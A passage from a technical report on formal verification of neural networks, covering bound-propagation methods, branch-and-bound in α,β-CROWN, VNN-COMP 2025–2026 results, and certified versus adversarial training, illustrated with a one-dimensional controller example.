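|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.1% | 26.4% |
| 0.03 | 20.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 53.4% | 98.0% |

At 0.05, the bounds certify only 2% of images, although PGD fails to break nearly 47%. Some of those images may have counterexamples that PGD missed.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope describes a set of points as a centre plus a sum of terms, each of which varies independently within a fixed interval. Neurons can share terms, which preserves the dependence between them. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope encloses the ReLU's curve between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new term to cover the gap between them. In the example, each ReLU becomes 0.5z + e with e between 0 and 0.5, so x' = 0.5x + 0.5(e₁ − e₂) and |x'| ≤ 0.75. As Salman and colleagues explain, zonotopes are linear bounds whose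 lower slope is fixed to equal the upper slope, here α = 0.5.

Zonotopes can bound a network's output in a single forward pass, but their errors accumulate. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) argues that this accumulation prevents them from scaling to deep networks and to many repeated steps, and proposes networks whose outputs are easy to bound without zonotopes.

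A star set adds linear inequalities that link a zonotope's terms, and can therefore impose y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line on an unstable ReLU's output y. These three inequalities form a triangle around the curve, so the verifier does not have to choose α. In the example, the triangle gives the exact bound |x'| ≤ 0.5. However, the verifier must solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for each range it computes. Star sets can also be fully exact if the verifier creates one set for the "on" case and another for the "off" case, but the number of sets may then double with each unstable neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the verifier nnenum starts with fast zonotopes and switches to more accurate star sets when necessary.

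### Semidefinite programs and quadratic constraints

The output y of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The product in the last condition makes the problem hard. A semidefinite program replaces the products of neuron values with the entries of a matrix and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, it preserves some of the dependence between them that intervals and triangles lose. On the running example, the semidefinite program also gives 0.5.

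The drawback of semidefinite programs is the computation they require, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call them computationally prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. Salman and colleagues also note that one-neuron relaxations can give tighter bounds, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

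Control engineers have long used a related tool, the quadratic constraint, because it works well with quadratic energy functions and can describe parts of a plant that aren't known exactly. A common constraint requires only that y lie between 0 and z, so a proof that relies on it must hold for every function with this property. In the example, the constraint lets x' be anything from 0 to x, so it isn't enough to prove that the state shrinks.

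Because of this conservatism, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the plant, and α,β-CROWN for the known equations. It certifies performance on regions of states up to 78 times larger than those from a method based purely on quadratic constraints. Part of the increase came from further training of the controller and a more flexible energy function.

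### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable s that must be 0 or 1 and adds the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces y = 0 and s = 1 forces y = z, so the encoding is exact. A solver searches over the values of s. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers reach the same result by combining logical reasoning about which neurons are on with arithmetic on their values. Some, such as dReal, also handle sines and products, whereas mixed-integer encodings work best for piecewise-linear functions.

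Both methods can be slow even on small networks. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier, took several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network with 300 neurons. They also ran a mixed-integer solver for up to an hour per problem on two digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons each, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For a network trained to have tight bounds, the solver finished and found that an adversary could cause exactly 14.45% of images to be misclassified. For a network trained on PGD counterexamples, it ran out of time on many images and could only show that the figure was between 16% and 34%.

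The table compares the methods on the running example.

| Method | Bound on \|x'\| | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | Dependence on shared inputs | About two network evaluations |
| Zonotopes | 0.75 | Free choice of the lower slope | One forward pass with extra terms |
| Linear bounds, tuned α | 0.5 | Dependence between unstable neurons | A backward pass per quantity, repeated to tune α |
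| Star sets with triangles | 0.5 | Dependence between unstable neurons | A linear program per range |
| Semidefinite program | 0.5 | Some of the links between products | Cubic in the number of neurons |
| Mixed-integer or SMT | 0.5 | Nothing, if the solver finishes | Exponential in the worst case |

### The limit of treating one neuron at a time

The running example is too easy to separate the stronger methods. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, discuss a harder one with a single ReLU:

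max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1].

The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Substituting this line gives an upper bound on the output of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Tuning α cannot help because the upper line has no free parameter. Rewriting the network does not help either, since no ReLU network that computes this function has exact bounds under one-neuron relaxations.

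The same loss can stop a verifier from proving a true specification. Suppose two margins a and b both lie in [0, 1], and the specification requires both to be non-negative. Written as one condition, this is min(a, b) ≥ 0, where min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Linear bounds certify only min(a, b) ≥ −0.5, so the verifier fails even though the specification follows directly from the given ranges. α,β-CROWN avoids the problem by checking the two conditions separately.

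Salman and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any method that encloses each nonlinear step separately, using only the ranges of that step's inputs. Such a method can't give tighter bounds than the linear program built from the tightest enclosures of this kind, which for ReLUs are the triangles. The limit covers intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and methods that work on the dual form of the problem.

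They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that linear program and measure how much looser the faster methods' bounds were. For the classifier trained on PGD counterexamples, solving the program proved only that an adversary breaks at most 62% of images, compared with 71% for a fast method and a true figure of at most 34%. In a second experiment, on ten digit images, they estimated the smallest change that causes an error. For networks not trained for tight bounds, the certified estimates were between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the changes that PGD found. Faster or better-tuned one-neuron methods could therefore close only a small part of the gap between certified and actual robustness.

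One way past the limit is to enclose the neuron together with the linear step that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest such enclosure, and its fast algorithm beats the best possible result under the older limit. In the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 − x₂ is never negative. Adding x₂ to both sides gives a bound of exactly 1. A triangle cannot express the bound 1 − x₂ because it depends on x₂ on its own, not only on the difference x₁ − x₂.

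Enclosing many neurons jointly reduces the error further but does not eliminate it. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest convex enclosure of every layer leaves an error that can be arbitrarily large for some networks. The error arises because a ReLU layer can turn a box into an L-shaped set, and any convex set around it must also contain the points between the two arms. If the next layers reach their minimum at one of those points, the verifier reports a minimum that no real input attains.

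The result still holds for relaxations that span several layers, as long as they do not span the whole network. Splitting the box into pieces makes the tightest layer-by-layer enclosure exact if every piece keeps a convex shape through all the layers. This enclosure never needs more pieces than one-neuron relaxations and sometimes needs exponentially fewer, but it takes a lot of computation for large networks.

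### How large a network one pass can handle

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that linear bound propagation scales to millions of neurons, but bounds that are quick to compute can still be too loose to use. The bounds do not stop being useful at any single network size. For the 200-neuron classifier trained on PGD counterexamples, even the best one-neuron relaxation fails on many images. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, by contrast, report that one run of α-CROWN, without any splitting, proved the property for a benchmark residual network that classifies images into 100 categories and has about 95 MB of weights.

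The shape of the input set also matters. Linear bounds suit boxes, where each coordinate varies independently. Some specifications limit the Euclidean norm of a disturbance, which gives a ball. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. This factor is about 2.4 for six sensor readings and about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

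SDP-CROWN is designed for ℓ2 balls of inputs. It replaces the constant term of each linear bound with a tighter one derived from a semidefinite program, which adds one parameter per layer. On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%. PGD attacks succeeded on 27.5%, so no sound method could have certified more than 72.5%. The simpler method of bounding the output change by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change certified 47.5%.

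Training had kept that classifier's layers from amplifying changes much. On five smaller networks without such training, SDP-CROWN certified between 9% and 42% of images. The 2026 method of Chiu and colleagues also tracks how each layer's weights rotate and stretch the set. Without splitting, it certified between 37.5% and 90.5% of images on the same five networks, where the PGD limits ranged from 53% to 98.5%.

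Image benchmarks like these allow only small changes to each image. A controller's specification may cover its whole operating range, such as every x in [−1, 1], which leaves many neurons unstable even in a small network. But a controller that reads a few state variables has an input box with few dimensions, so it is practical for a verifier to split the box into many pieces and bound the output on each.

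## Running attacks and proofs in one verifier

The leading verifiers run attacks and compute bounds on the same problem. If neither settles whether the specification holds on the whole box, the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones and tries both again on each, a method called branch-and-bound. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds because more ReLUs become stable. They also help the attacks, because a small failure region fills a larger share of the box containing it and random starting points hit it more often.

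### The pipeline of α,β-CROWN

On control problems, α,β-CROWN usually works in three stages, as Li and colleagues describe. It first runs PGD on the whole box from a large batch of starting points and stops if it finds a counterexample. If PGD finds nothing, it makes a single pass of bound propagation, which may prove the specification. If that pass doesn't prove it, the verifier keeps the ranges computed for the inner neurons and starts branch-and-bound, the slowest stage.

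Branch-and-bound keeps a stack of boxes that it still has to settle. At first the stack holds only the original box. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of boxes off the stack.
2. Compute a certified lower bound on F for each box and discard every box whose bound is positive.
3. Attack each remaining box, and stop with the answer "violated" if the attack finds a counterexample.
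4. Split each remaining box in two and put both halves on the stack.

When the stack is empty, the discarded boxes cover the whole original box, so the specification holds. If the verifier reaches the time limit first, it returns "unknown". A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Without the attack in the third step, the loop would run until it timed out on a false specification. A box that contains a counterexample cannot have a positive lower bound, so at least one half would remain unproven after every split. The attack ends the loop as soon as it finds a counterexample.

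The same loop handles specifications with several conditions. If all conditions must hold, the verifier puts each one on the stack as a separate problem. If only one must hold, the verifier settles a box once any margin has a positive lower bound, and it can use a different margin for each box. For example, "if the state is within distance 1 of the target, then g(x) ≤ 0" means that either the distance exceeds 1 or g(x) ≤ 0. The verifier uses the first condition for boxes far from the target and the second for boxes close to it.

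### The spike, box by box

The spike controller from the section on attacks shows how the bounds help the search. Its spike lies between x = 0.04 and x = 0.06, and PGD with steps of 0.005 reaches it only from starting points between 0 and 0.06.

The table shows the box that contains the peak as the verifier halves it. The third column gives the upper bound on x' from linear bound propagation with the best slopes α.

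| Halvings | Box | Certified upper bound on x' | Starts that land on the spike | Starts from which PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | 199.8 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | [0, 1] | 19.0 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | 18.0 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | [0, 0.25] | 16.0 | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | [0, 0.125] | 12.0 | 16% | 48% |
| 5 | [0, 0.0625] | 4.0 | 32% | 96% |
| 6 | [0.0313, 0.0625] | 3.0 | 64% | 92% |
| 7 | [0.0469, 0.0625] | 2.1 | 84% | 84% |

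In each of the first six splits, the verifier proves the other half immediately. Every ReLU is stable there, so the linear bound is exact. The bounds on the boxes in the table are far too loose to constrain x' usefully, but discarding the proven halves leaves the attack with less and less space to search.

If the verifier runs ten PGD starts in each of the first five boxes of the table, instead of 50 in the whole box, the probability that all 50 miss the spike falls from 22% to about 1 in 100,000.

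The bounds can also provide a starting point for an attack. The seventh split leaves a second undecided box, [0.0313, 0.0469], where linear bound propagation gives x' ≤ 88.5x − 2.75. This bound is highest at the right end of the box. Evaluating the network there gives x' = 1.4, so that point is a counterexample, found without a search.

The same splits lead to a proof if the specification is true. Suppose the spike adds 1.8 to the command instead of 4, so that x' peaks at 0.925 and no attack can succeed. After seven halvings, the bound on the box around the peak is 0.97, and the verifier has proved all eight pieces with 15 bound computations. A uniform grid of pieces as small as the smallest of these would need 128 bound computations.

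### Choosing which edge to split

With several inputs, the verifier must also decide which edge of the box to cut. The simplest rule cuts the longest. α,β-CROWN usually prefers a rule that uses the linear bound it has just computed, F(x) ≥ a·x + b. It cuts the coordinate i with the largest value of

|a_i| · (u_i − l_i),

where l_i and u_i are the ends of that coordinate's interval. The product measures how much the bound changes from one end of the interval to the other. Suppose a position ranges over 10 metres with a coefficient of 0.01, and an angle ranges over 0.4 radians with a coefficient of 2. The products are 0.1 and 0.8, so the verifier cuts the angle, although its interval is 25 times shorter.

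Li and colleagues note that this rule does not always improve the bound. It can fail on the spike, for example, when a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 acts on the plant and x ranges over the box [0, 1]. With the best α, the upper bound is x' ≤ 19.025 + w. The coefficient of x is zero, so the rule cuts w. Since w enters the equation linearly, cutting it removes none of the looseness, and the rule would choose w again at the next split. The longest-edge rule would cut x instead. Some verifiers avoid this problem by trying several candidate splits and keeping the one that gives the best bounds.

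### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can also split on an unstable ReLU instead of an input, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". For example, linear bounds on max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over [0, 1]² give a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1. The output is x₁ when the neuron is on and x₂ when it is off. Both are at most 1, so one split gives the exact maximum. Repeatedly halving the input ranges never does, because a square piece of width w in the corner where both inputs reach 1 still has a bound of 1 + w/2.

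The split also adds a condition on the inputs, such as z ≥ 0 for a neuron with input z in the "on" branch. Plain linear bounds over a box ignore this condition. β-CROWN, which gave the verifier the β in its name, includes it by subtracting βz from the lower bound for some β ≥ 0. The bound remains valid in that branch because βz is never negative there, and gradient ascent can tune β as it tunes α. For example, consider a lower bound for x on [−1, 1] given that x ≥ 0. Ignoring the condition gives −1. Subtracting βx leaves (1 − β)x, whose minimum over the box is −(1 − β) for β ≤ 1, so β = 1 gives the exact answer, 0.

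Whether splitting inputs or neurons works better depends mainly on the number of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Input splitting suits a controller with a few state variables, but not an image classifier with 3,072 inputs. For controllers, it also tightens the bounds on sines and products in the plant.

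### Cutting away what is already proved

Halving a box does not use the linear bounds the verifier has already computed. If F(x) ≥ a·x + b, every point where a·x + b is positive is already proven safe, even if a·x + b is not positive elsewhere in the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses such linear constraints to shrink the boxes and tighten the ranges of the inner neurons, with a specialised GPU procedure instead of an external solver.

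At the lower spike, for example, the box [0.0313, 0.0625] is still undecided after six halvings, with an upper bound of 1.375 on x'. Setting α = 0 gives x' ≤ 72.5x − 2.25, which is at most 1 when x ≤ 0.0448. Setting α = 1 gives x' ≤ 6.75 − 107.5x, which is at most 1 when x ≥ 0.0535. Only the interval between these two points, 28% of the box, remains undecided. The upper bound on x' there is 0.925, so the verifier finishes without a seventh halving.

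The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. In their entry to the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, its developers say the method can reduce both problem size and running time by more than 50% when the verifier checks neural Lyapunov functions.

CORA instead encloses the unsafe inputs. It encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope, uses the specification to narrow down which inputs could lead to an unsafe output, and repeats this on the smaller set. For the original spike, the unsafe inputs lie between about 0.045 and 0.055. For the lower spike there are none, and CORA proves the specification if the enclosure becomes empty. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

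### NeuralSAT and NNV

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adapts conflict-driven clause learning, a method from solvers for logical formulas. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and fixes the variables one at a time. When bounds show that a combination of states cannot contain a counterexample, NeuralSAT identifies the states responsible and records a rule against combining them. The rule applies to every other branch.

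In the spike controller, one neuron switches on at x = 0.04 and another at x = 0.05, so the second cannot be on while the first is off. Once a solver has learned this, it can skip eight of the 32 possible combinations of the five neurons without computing any bounds for them. An ordinary branch-and-bound search might reject the same pair of states repeatedly in different parts of its tree.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first runs a fixed number of simulations. If none breaks the specification, NNV computes reachable sets with a coarse method, then with a more precise one, and finally, where feasible, with exact star sets. The exact method can return the complete set of counterexamples, whereas an attack returns single points. For networks too large for any of these methods, NNV offers a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

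### Why the worst case stays exponential

The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a method that could always quickly find one or rule one out would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles as networks. Such a puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three parts, such as "A or not B or C". With true written as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Summing one such neuron per clause gives an output that is 0 exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle. The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, but a second output can exclude these, because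 A − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is 0 or 1.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses this type of encoding for 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. The 2026 results, reported by Ladner and colleagues, show how much harder the proofs are than the attacks. NNV and its Python successor n2v found all 50 solutions but proved none of the other 50 puzzles unsolvable. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, found 49 solutions. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave the right answer for all 100 puzzles. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case as problems grow, because the puzzles have at most 100 variables.

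With input splitting, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every edge of a box once produces 2ᵈ pieces for d inputs, which is 32 pieces for five inputs and about two million for 21. A 20-step check of the one-dimensional loop with a disturbance at every step has 21 inputs.

However, a verifier rarely has to split everywhere, and its speed depends on how early its bounds can discard a box. A failure that occupies 0.5% of the range of each of six state variables fills about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the full box, and 46 halvings shrink the full box to that size. If the bounds prove the other half safe at almost every split, the verifier can reach the failure quickly, which random sampling could not do. If they prove nothing until the boxes are that small, the number of boxes doubles 46 times, to about 70 trillion, and the verifier does no better than sampling.

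### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost and normally limit each benchmark to six hours in total. They then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, which gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

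α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, seven tools completed it, and the main track had 16 benchmarks. The 2026 competition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon in July, had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track.

| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
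| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | 0 |

The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the techniques in this section and solved 3,108 problems without a penalty, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

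SobolBox came last in 2025 and second to last in 2026, ahead only of Agate, which lost its points because of a bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Most of SobolBox's 2025 points came from "no violation" verdicts it had not proved. An attack that answers only "violated" or "unknown" can earn points only on false specifications. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 1,182 problems by counterexample and 1,982 by proof, so a perfect attack would have earned points on only 37% of the problems α,β-CROWN solved.

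The 2026 rules also changed how the organisers check counterexamples. Previously, they allowed a tolerance for rounding differences, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. The organisers now evaluate every counterexample in one fixed software environment. An input that misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that claims a proof.

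The gap between tools is especially wide on control benchmarks. In one, a small network controls a simulated quadrotor, and the tools check whether a Lyapunov function decreases as required. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems. NNV solved nine and PyRAT eight, all by finding counterexamples. Another benchmark covers nine control tasks and combines the controller, plant and safety certificate for each into a single network. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 of its problems. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, found all six violations but proved none of the other six properties.

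### Progress on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the oldest common test for verifiers. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

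When the Reluplex researchers first posed these queries, solving them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query, so all 186 fit into six hours. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. On the first 45 queries, all of which hold, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per query after start-up. NNV took 19 to 98 seconds and failed on one. Part of the progress since 2017 comes from hardware, because the leading tools now run on GPUs.

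SuperSimple's results suggest how much of the progress comes from splitting. It solved 92 of the queries, 54 by proof and 38 by counterexample. The full pipelines added 85 proofs and nine counterexamples, although a stronger opening attack may explain some of the nine. The method has also reached commercial software. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, has been available since the 2026a release of MATLAB, an engineering package.

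These queries cover only the networks. They do not show whether two aircraft that follow the advice will stay apart, because that depends on the closed loop.

Solving one network of 300 neurons does not mean that every network of that size is easy, because difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The Relusplitter benchmark contains existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The one-dimensional controller in this report is a small example of the same kind of rewriting, since ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) is −x written with two unstable neurons. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter problems, while SuperSimple solved 52.

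### What the scores do not measure

The share of benchmark problems that tools prove does not show how often networks are safe, because designers choose the problems for their difficulty. For a benchmark of two small image-recognising transformers, the designers ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and discarded every image for which it found a counterexample. They also discarded the images that a simple bound could prove. In 2026, no tool found a violation among the remaining 200 images, as the filtering made likely. The designers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the size of the allowed change and the limit on the error until PGD no longer succeeded.

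Other benchmarks have the opposite bias. The safeNLP benchmark tests small networks that classify sentences, and 662 of its 1,080 problems have counterexamples. That is more than half of the 1,182 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in the whole main track. SuperSimple found all 662 but only 345 of the other 520, so plain PGD looks stronger in the overall total than on most of the individual benchmarks.

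Removing problems that PGD can break also makes wrong proofs harder to detect. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer images. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks or a bug, and the organisers cannot tell which if nobody has a counterexample. They scale scores to the best tool, so α,β-CROWN received only 61.5 points on this benchmark.

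The final benchmark of this kind contains problems that are still too hard for α,β-CROWN. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to certify, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The timeout rate was 1.3% on the two networks with the largest allowed change to each pixel and 14.3% on the worst network. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 problems, deliberately including slow and unsolved ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

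## Training a network on attacks and proven bounds together

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. If the loss also accounts for attacks or certified bounds, training can make the network harder to attack, easier to verify, or both. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on image classifiers.

### The min-max objective

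Let θ stand for the weights and B(x) for a box around the training example x. For an image, the box usually contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most ε. Robust training looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average over x of max loss(θ, x̃), where x̃ ranges over B(x).

For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t)), where y_t is the score of the correct class and the sum is over the scores yᵢ of the wrong classes. The loss is close to zero when y_t is much larger than every yᵢ.

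Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would have to do it for every example at every step. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, replaces the maximum with the loss at a point that PGD finds. Certified training replaces it with a proven upper bound. A verifier bounds each score difference yᵢ − y_t from above over the whole box, and the loss formula then uses these bounds instead of the true differences. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained ReLU classifiers this way early on. The true worst-case loss lies between the two:

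L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_certified.

The order is the reverse of the one for margins, because the loss rises as the margin falls.

### One trainable weight

The one-dimensional loop shows how much the choice of loss matters. Suppose the controller has a single trainable weight k, so that π(x) = k · (ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)) and x' = (1 − 0.5k)x. If the loss is the largest |x'| over [−1, 1], it equals exactly |1 − 0.5k|. This is zero at k = 2, where the controller brings the state to its target in one step.

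PGD reaches an end of the box and so computes this loss exactly. Training on the attack therefore finds k = 2.

Interval bounds give |x'| ≤ 1 + 0.5k. This bound grows with k, so training on it drives k to 0. The verifier can then prove |x'| ≤ 1 immediately, but only because the controller does nothing.

Linear bounds with the best slope bound the loss by 1 − 0.5k for k up to 4/3 and by 0.25k above that. Training on them stops at k = 4/3, where x' = x/3 and the bound is exact. The controller at k = 2 is better, with a true loss of zero, but it is harder to verify because its linear bound is 0.5.

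### What adversarial training leaves to the verifier

Real networks show the same conflict on a much larger scale. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared eight training methods using the same seven-layer network and tuning procedure. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the network trained on PGD attacks classified 88.7% of test images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 72.4%. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

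Ten images are a small sample, but De Palma (2026) found a similar result with 500 in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. An adversarially trained network withstood AutoAttack on 73.3% of all test images, while branch-and-bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500. Nobody knows how many of the images that withstood the attack but were not certified have counterexamples.

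The main reason is the number of unstable neurons, which are those that could switch on or off within the box. An attack loss depends only on the network's output at one point, so it does nothing to keep the ranges of the inner neurons narrow across the box. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) used interval bounds to count unstable neurons and found 65.5% after PGD training and 1.18% after training on interval bounds. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is 655 unstable neurons instead of about 12, so trying every on/off combination would take 2⁶⁵⁵ cases instead of about 4,000. The early bounds on the PGD-trained network are also too loose to discard many of those cases.

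Interval bounds exaggerate the difference because they are looser on the PGD-trained network. Mao and colleagues therefore also sampled 50 perturbed copies of each image and counted the neurons that switched, which gives a lower bound on the number that can switch. On handwritten digits, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with an improved form of adversarial training.

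### What certified training costs in accuracy

The most common form of certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), whose bounds grow quickly with depth. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100, while a ReLU shrinks it, by about half if the box is very wide. If each linear layer widened the box 10 times and each ReLU halved it, six layers of each would widen it more than 15,000 times. Training therefore starts with ε = 0 and raises it gradually. The original method also starts with the ordinary loss and shifts weight to the certified loss as ε grows.

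The resulting networks are easy to verify. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the IBP-trained network withstood attacks on 56.10% of CIFAR-10 images, and the verifier certified 55.99%, leaving almost no images undecided. But the network classified only 67.5% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 91.3% after ordinary training, and it withstood attacks on fewer images than the PGD-trained network.

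Müller and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy by splitting the certified loss into two parts. One depends on the scores at the centre of the box, and the other on the width of the box at the output. Training can narrow the output box by shrinking weights, as it did with k in the one-dimensional loop, and by switching neurons off. On unperturbed images, 26% of the neurons in the IBP-trained network were active, compared with 37% in the PGD-trained one.

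### Attacking inside the relaxed set

Several methods combine the two losses. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), in which the attack searches among the values that a verifier's relaxation allows, instead of among real inputs. At layer i, these values form a zonotope, which *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) describes as

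Cᵢ = {aᵢ + Aᵢv : every entry of v lies in [−1, 1]},

where aᵢ is the centre and the matrix Aᵢ sets the shape. PGD looks for the v that gives the highest loss after the remaining layers. Training lowers that loss by adjusting those layers, then freezes the next layer and repeats the process one layer deeper.

In the one-dimensional loop, freezing the first layer leaves k to train. With e₁ and e₂ as the errors of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 0.5, the zonotope gives

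x' = (1 − 0.5k)x + 0.5k(e₁ − e₂).

At k = 1 the attack finds x = 1, e₁ = 0.5 and e₂ = 0, which give x' = 0.75, above the true maximum of 0.5. The attack sets the two ReLU outputs to 0 and 0.5, but their actual values at x = 1 are 0 and 1. Lowering this loss leads to k = 2, where the zonotope's bound is 0.5.

COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with 78.4% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images). The best competing method at the time certified 54.0% with 71.5% clean accuracy. But at 8/255, COLT certified only 27.5%, fewer than IBP did. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) points out that in this approach, strong attacks are easy to find well inside a loose relaxed set, and lowering the loss at those points does not guarantee a tighter set.

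A later method, TAPS, splits the network in two. It computes interval bounds for the first part and runs PGD through the second. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

### A small box around the attack

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, computes interval bounds only on a small part of the input box. It takes three steps:

1. Run PGD on the whole box to find a point x_adv with a high loss.
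2. Choose a fraction λ and move x_adv just far enough inwards that a box of half-width λε around it fits inside the original.
3. Compute the certified loss on that small box.

With λ = 0 this method is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP. In the one-dimensional loop with λ = 0.1, PGD finds x = 1 and the small box is [0.8, 1], where both ReLUs are stable. At k = 1, the interval bound on |x'| over the small box is 0.6. The true value is 0.5, and the interval bound over the whole box is 1.5. For any λ below 0.5, the loss is lowest at k = 2. For λ above 0.5, the small box crosses zero, both ReLUs become unstable, and training drives k to 0 again.

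The SABR loss is not a proven bound, because the worst point may lie outside the small box. If the controller also had the spike at x = 0.05 and the attack ended at x = 1, the loss would not account for the spike. A guarantee therefore requires verifying the whole box after training.

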